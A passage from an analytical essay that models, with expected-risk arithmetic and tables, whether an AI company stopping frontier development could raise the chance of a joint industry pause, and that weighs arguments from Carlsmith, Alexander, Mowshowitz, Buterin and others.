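Suppose a joint pause has a 10% chance of happening even if the company continues. With Carlsmith's figures, stopping raises the expected risk by 9 percentage points if it doesn't change that chance, and each point it adds to the chance lowers the risk by half a point. Stopping and continuing therefore carry the same overall risk, 46%, if stopping raises the chance of a joint pause by 18 points, to 28%.

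Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | *S* | *H* | *J* | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 50% | 60% | 10% | 18 points |
| The company is no safer than its rival | 50% | 50% | 10% | Any rise |
| The company would use its lead very well | 10% | 30% | 5% | 72 points |
| Racing almost always ends in disaster | 90% | 92% | 10% | 2 points |
| A joint pause achieves little | 50% | 60% | 45% | 60 points |
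| The company resumes quickly if nobody follows | 50% | 52% | 10% | 4 points |

The last row represents Irving's conditional pause. It needs a much smaller rise because the company loses little if the attempt fails, though a short pause also gives rivals less time and less reason to join.

The number of rivals matters because a joint pause may need all of them. The table below shows how likely each rival must be to follow if the company is to break even. It keeps Carlsmith's figures and the 10% starting chance, and assumes that each rival decides independently.

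| Rivals that must join | If the company gives up its lead for good | If it resumes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% |
| 4 | 73% | 61% |
| 19 | 94% | 90% |

These probabilities would be lower if each company that joined encouraged the next, as it would in a stag hunt. A larger group might also include another careful company just behind the leader. In that case, stopping would add less risk, and a smaller rise would justify it.

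### The numbers the two sides dispute

Alexander's case depends on a large gap between *H* and *S*, meaning the careful company would be much safer than its rivals. Buterin objects that companies are poor judges of this. Mowshowitz's point that Anthropic encourages others to race suggests the gap might even be negative, because rivals might slow down if Anthropic did. Stopping would then lower the risk even without a joint pause. But rivals might also speed up, as they do under some conditions in Gan's model, which would widen the gap.

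They also disagree about how dangerous AI would be in the careful company's hands. The 10% risk in the third row of the table matches Alexander's estimate for a very good version of Plan C, but 25% is closer to his overall estimate. If the risk is 25% when the company stays, 35% when it hands over the lead and 5% after a joint pause, stopping would need to raise the chance of a joint pause by 30 points. Mowshowitz thinks people can reasonably put the risk at 90% or more. He argues that even companies that had solved alignment might have disastrous plans for using the resulting AI, and that the current quality of work inside AI companies suggests they would fail to carry out a workable safety plan.

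There is less evidence about how much one company's pause would raise the chance of a joint pause. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and no developer paused. But that request came from outsiders, and a company that had stopped its own training might be more persuasive.

Supporters of stopping can point to the effect of individual resignations. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, describes lawmakers rushing to learn about AI risk after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, and nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the resignation. A company's pause might attract more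 attention than one employee's departure, but voters cannot join a pause themselves, so they would have to persuade a government to act. That could take longer than the company can wait.

Some rivals have said they would like to pause if everyone did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He replied, "I think so," but added that coordination was hard, according to the transcript in Shapira (*Special Report*). If Hassabis and Anthropic both meant what they said, the race between the two companies looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But a pause by one developer would meet only a small part of the condition put to Hassabis.
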